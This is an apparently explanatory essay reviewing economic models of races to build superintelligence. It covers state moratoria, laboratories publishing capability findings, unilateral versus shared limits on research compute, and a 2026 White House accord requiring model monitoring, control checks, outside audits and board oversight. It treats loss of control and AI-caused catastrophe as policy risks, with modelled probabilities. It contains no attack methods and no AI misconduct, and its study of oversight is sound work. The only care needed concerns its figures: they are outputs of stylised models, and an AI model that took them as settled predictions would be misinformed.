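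Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as costly. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed later that year. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government considers a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), a co-author of the moratorium model, welcomed these calls in *Statement* but wanted practical solutions.

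The model stops when one state builds superintelligence, although its authors acknowledge that the loser might continue and build its own. In that case, pausing alone could achieve more than it does in the model. Suppose both states eventually build superintelligence, and racing gives each one's system an independent 15 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. Pausing alone then reduces the total risk from 28 to 15 percent, and the threshold of 8.9 in the first row falls to about 1.6. However, a state that earns continuing rewards from AI would lose income while it paused, a cost that the model omits.

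### Publishing every discovery

In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish all their capability findings slow to the pace they would choose together, partly because none can get ahead. Removing the contest for the prize would, on its own, cut capability research to 0.33 percent of computing power. Publication cuts average research further, to 0.06 percent. Each laboratory's research then brings forward everyone's arrival and affects the danger from all of them, so each weighs the whole industry's danger against the benefit of arriving sooner.

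Gan treats full, immediate publication as an ideal case, since late or incomplete publication would restore some of the incentive to hurry. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model excludes, and someone would have to enforce publication. Fudenberg and Koh recommend revealing how capable a company's models are, which, unlike publishing findings, does not help rivals catch up.

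Publication could also keep competitors level in an endless race with continuous payoffs. It would remove the fear of falling behind, but firms would still race if advancing together was worth the danger. Publication would weaken their reason to pay for research, since competitors would get the results for free. The laboratories in Gan's model do not face this problem because research has no separate cost for them.

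### One laboratory's restraint and a common limit

Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a limit on all three. In Gan's baseline, each laboratory spends half its computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The table shows the effect of cutting that share at one laboratory or at all three.

| Reduced research share | Rivals' share if only one laboratory cuts | Probability of catastrophe if only one cuts | Probability if all cut |
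|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one laboratory almost stops, its two rivals slow down somewhat. Each rival now has about an even chance of winning, so it has slightly less to gain from extra speed. Even so, one laboratory's restraint achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a limit on all three would.

A fairly modest limit on all laboratories does better than a near-total stop by one. If the limit is allowed to delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 47 percent. But the laboratories would not keep a voluntary promise to stay at the pace that is jointly best for them, because each would gain by speeding up again.

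Continuing rewards could make it easier to sustain a common limit on the share of computing power used for research. Companies could use the spare computing power to serve customers, and they would have future profits to lose if a violation led to retaliation. But in an endless race, a fixed limit on the research share would weaken over time. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, companies would have to cut the permitted share by three-quarters each year to keep research at a constant speed, and by more if AI made research more productive. A secret violation could also produce a lasting lead.

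Companies that agree on such a limit may violate competition law. Gan distinguishes a limit on research from an agreement on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, use an outside auditor and give oversight to an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and does not limit speed. Wheeler objects that companies can define the scope of their own oversight (2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

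Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory would gain as much from speed as before. The accord could still reduce the danger if audits led to more safety research. If every laboratory raised the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent. Adding a common limit on research to this higher safety share would reduce the probability to 4 percent.

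Audits might instead make safety research more productive. A 25 percent improvement would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 63 percent if laboratories kept working at the same speed. But they would speed up in response, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent. Making the audits compulsory would not remove the incentive to speed up.

Audits could do more if companies care about continuing income, which Gan's model excludes. Customers who saw the audit results might choose more careful companies. Caution would then earn an interim reward, which can sustain it in Abraham and colleagues' model. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic had long tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, but argues that this is not enough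 without pacing.
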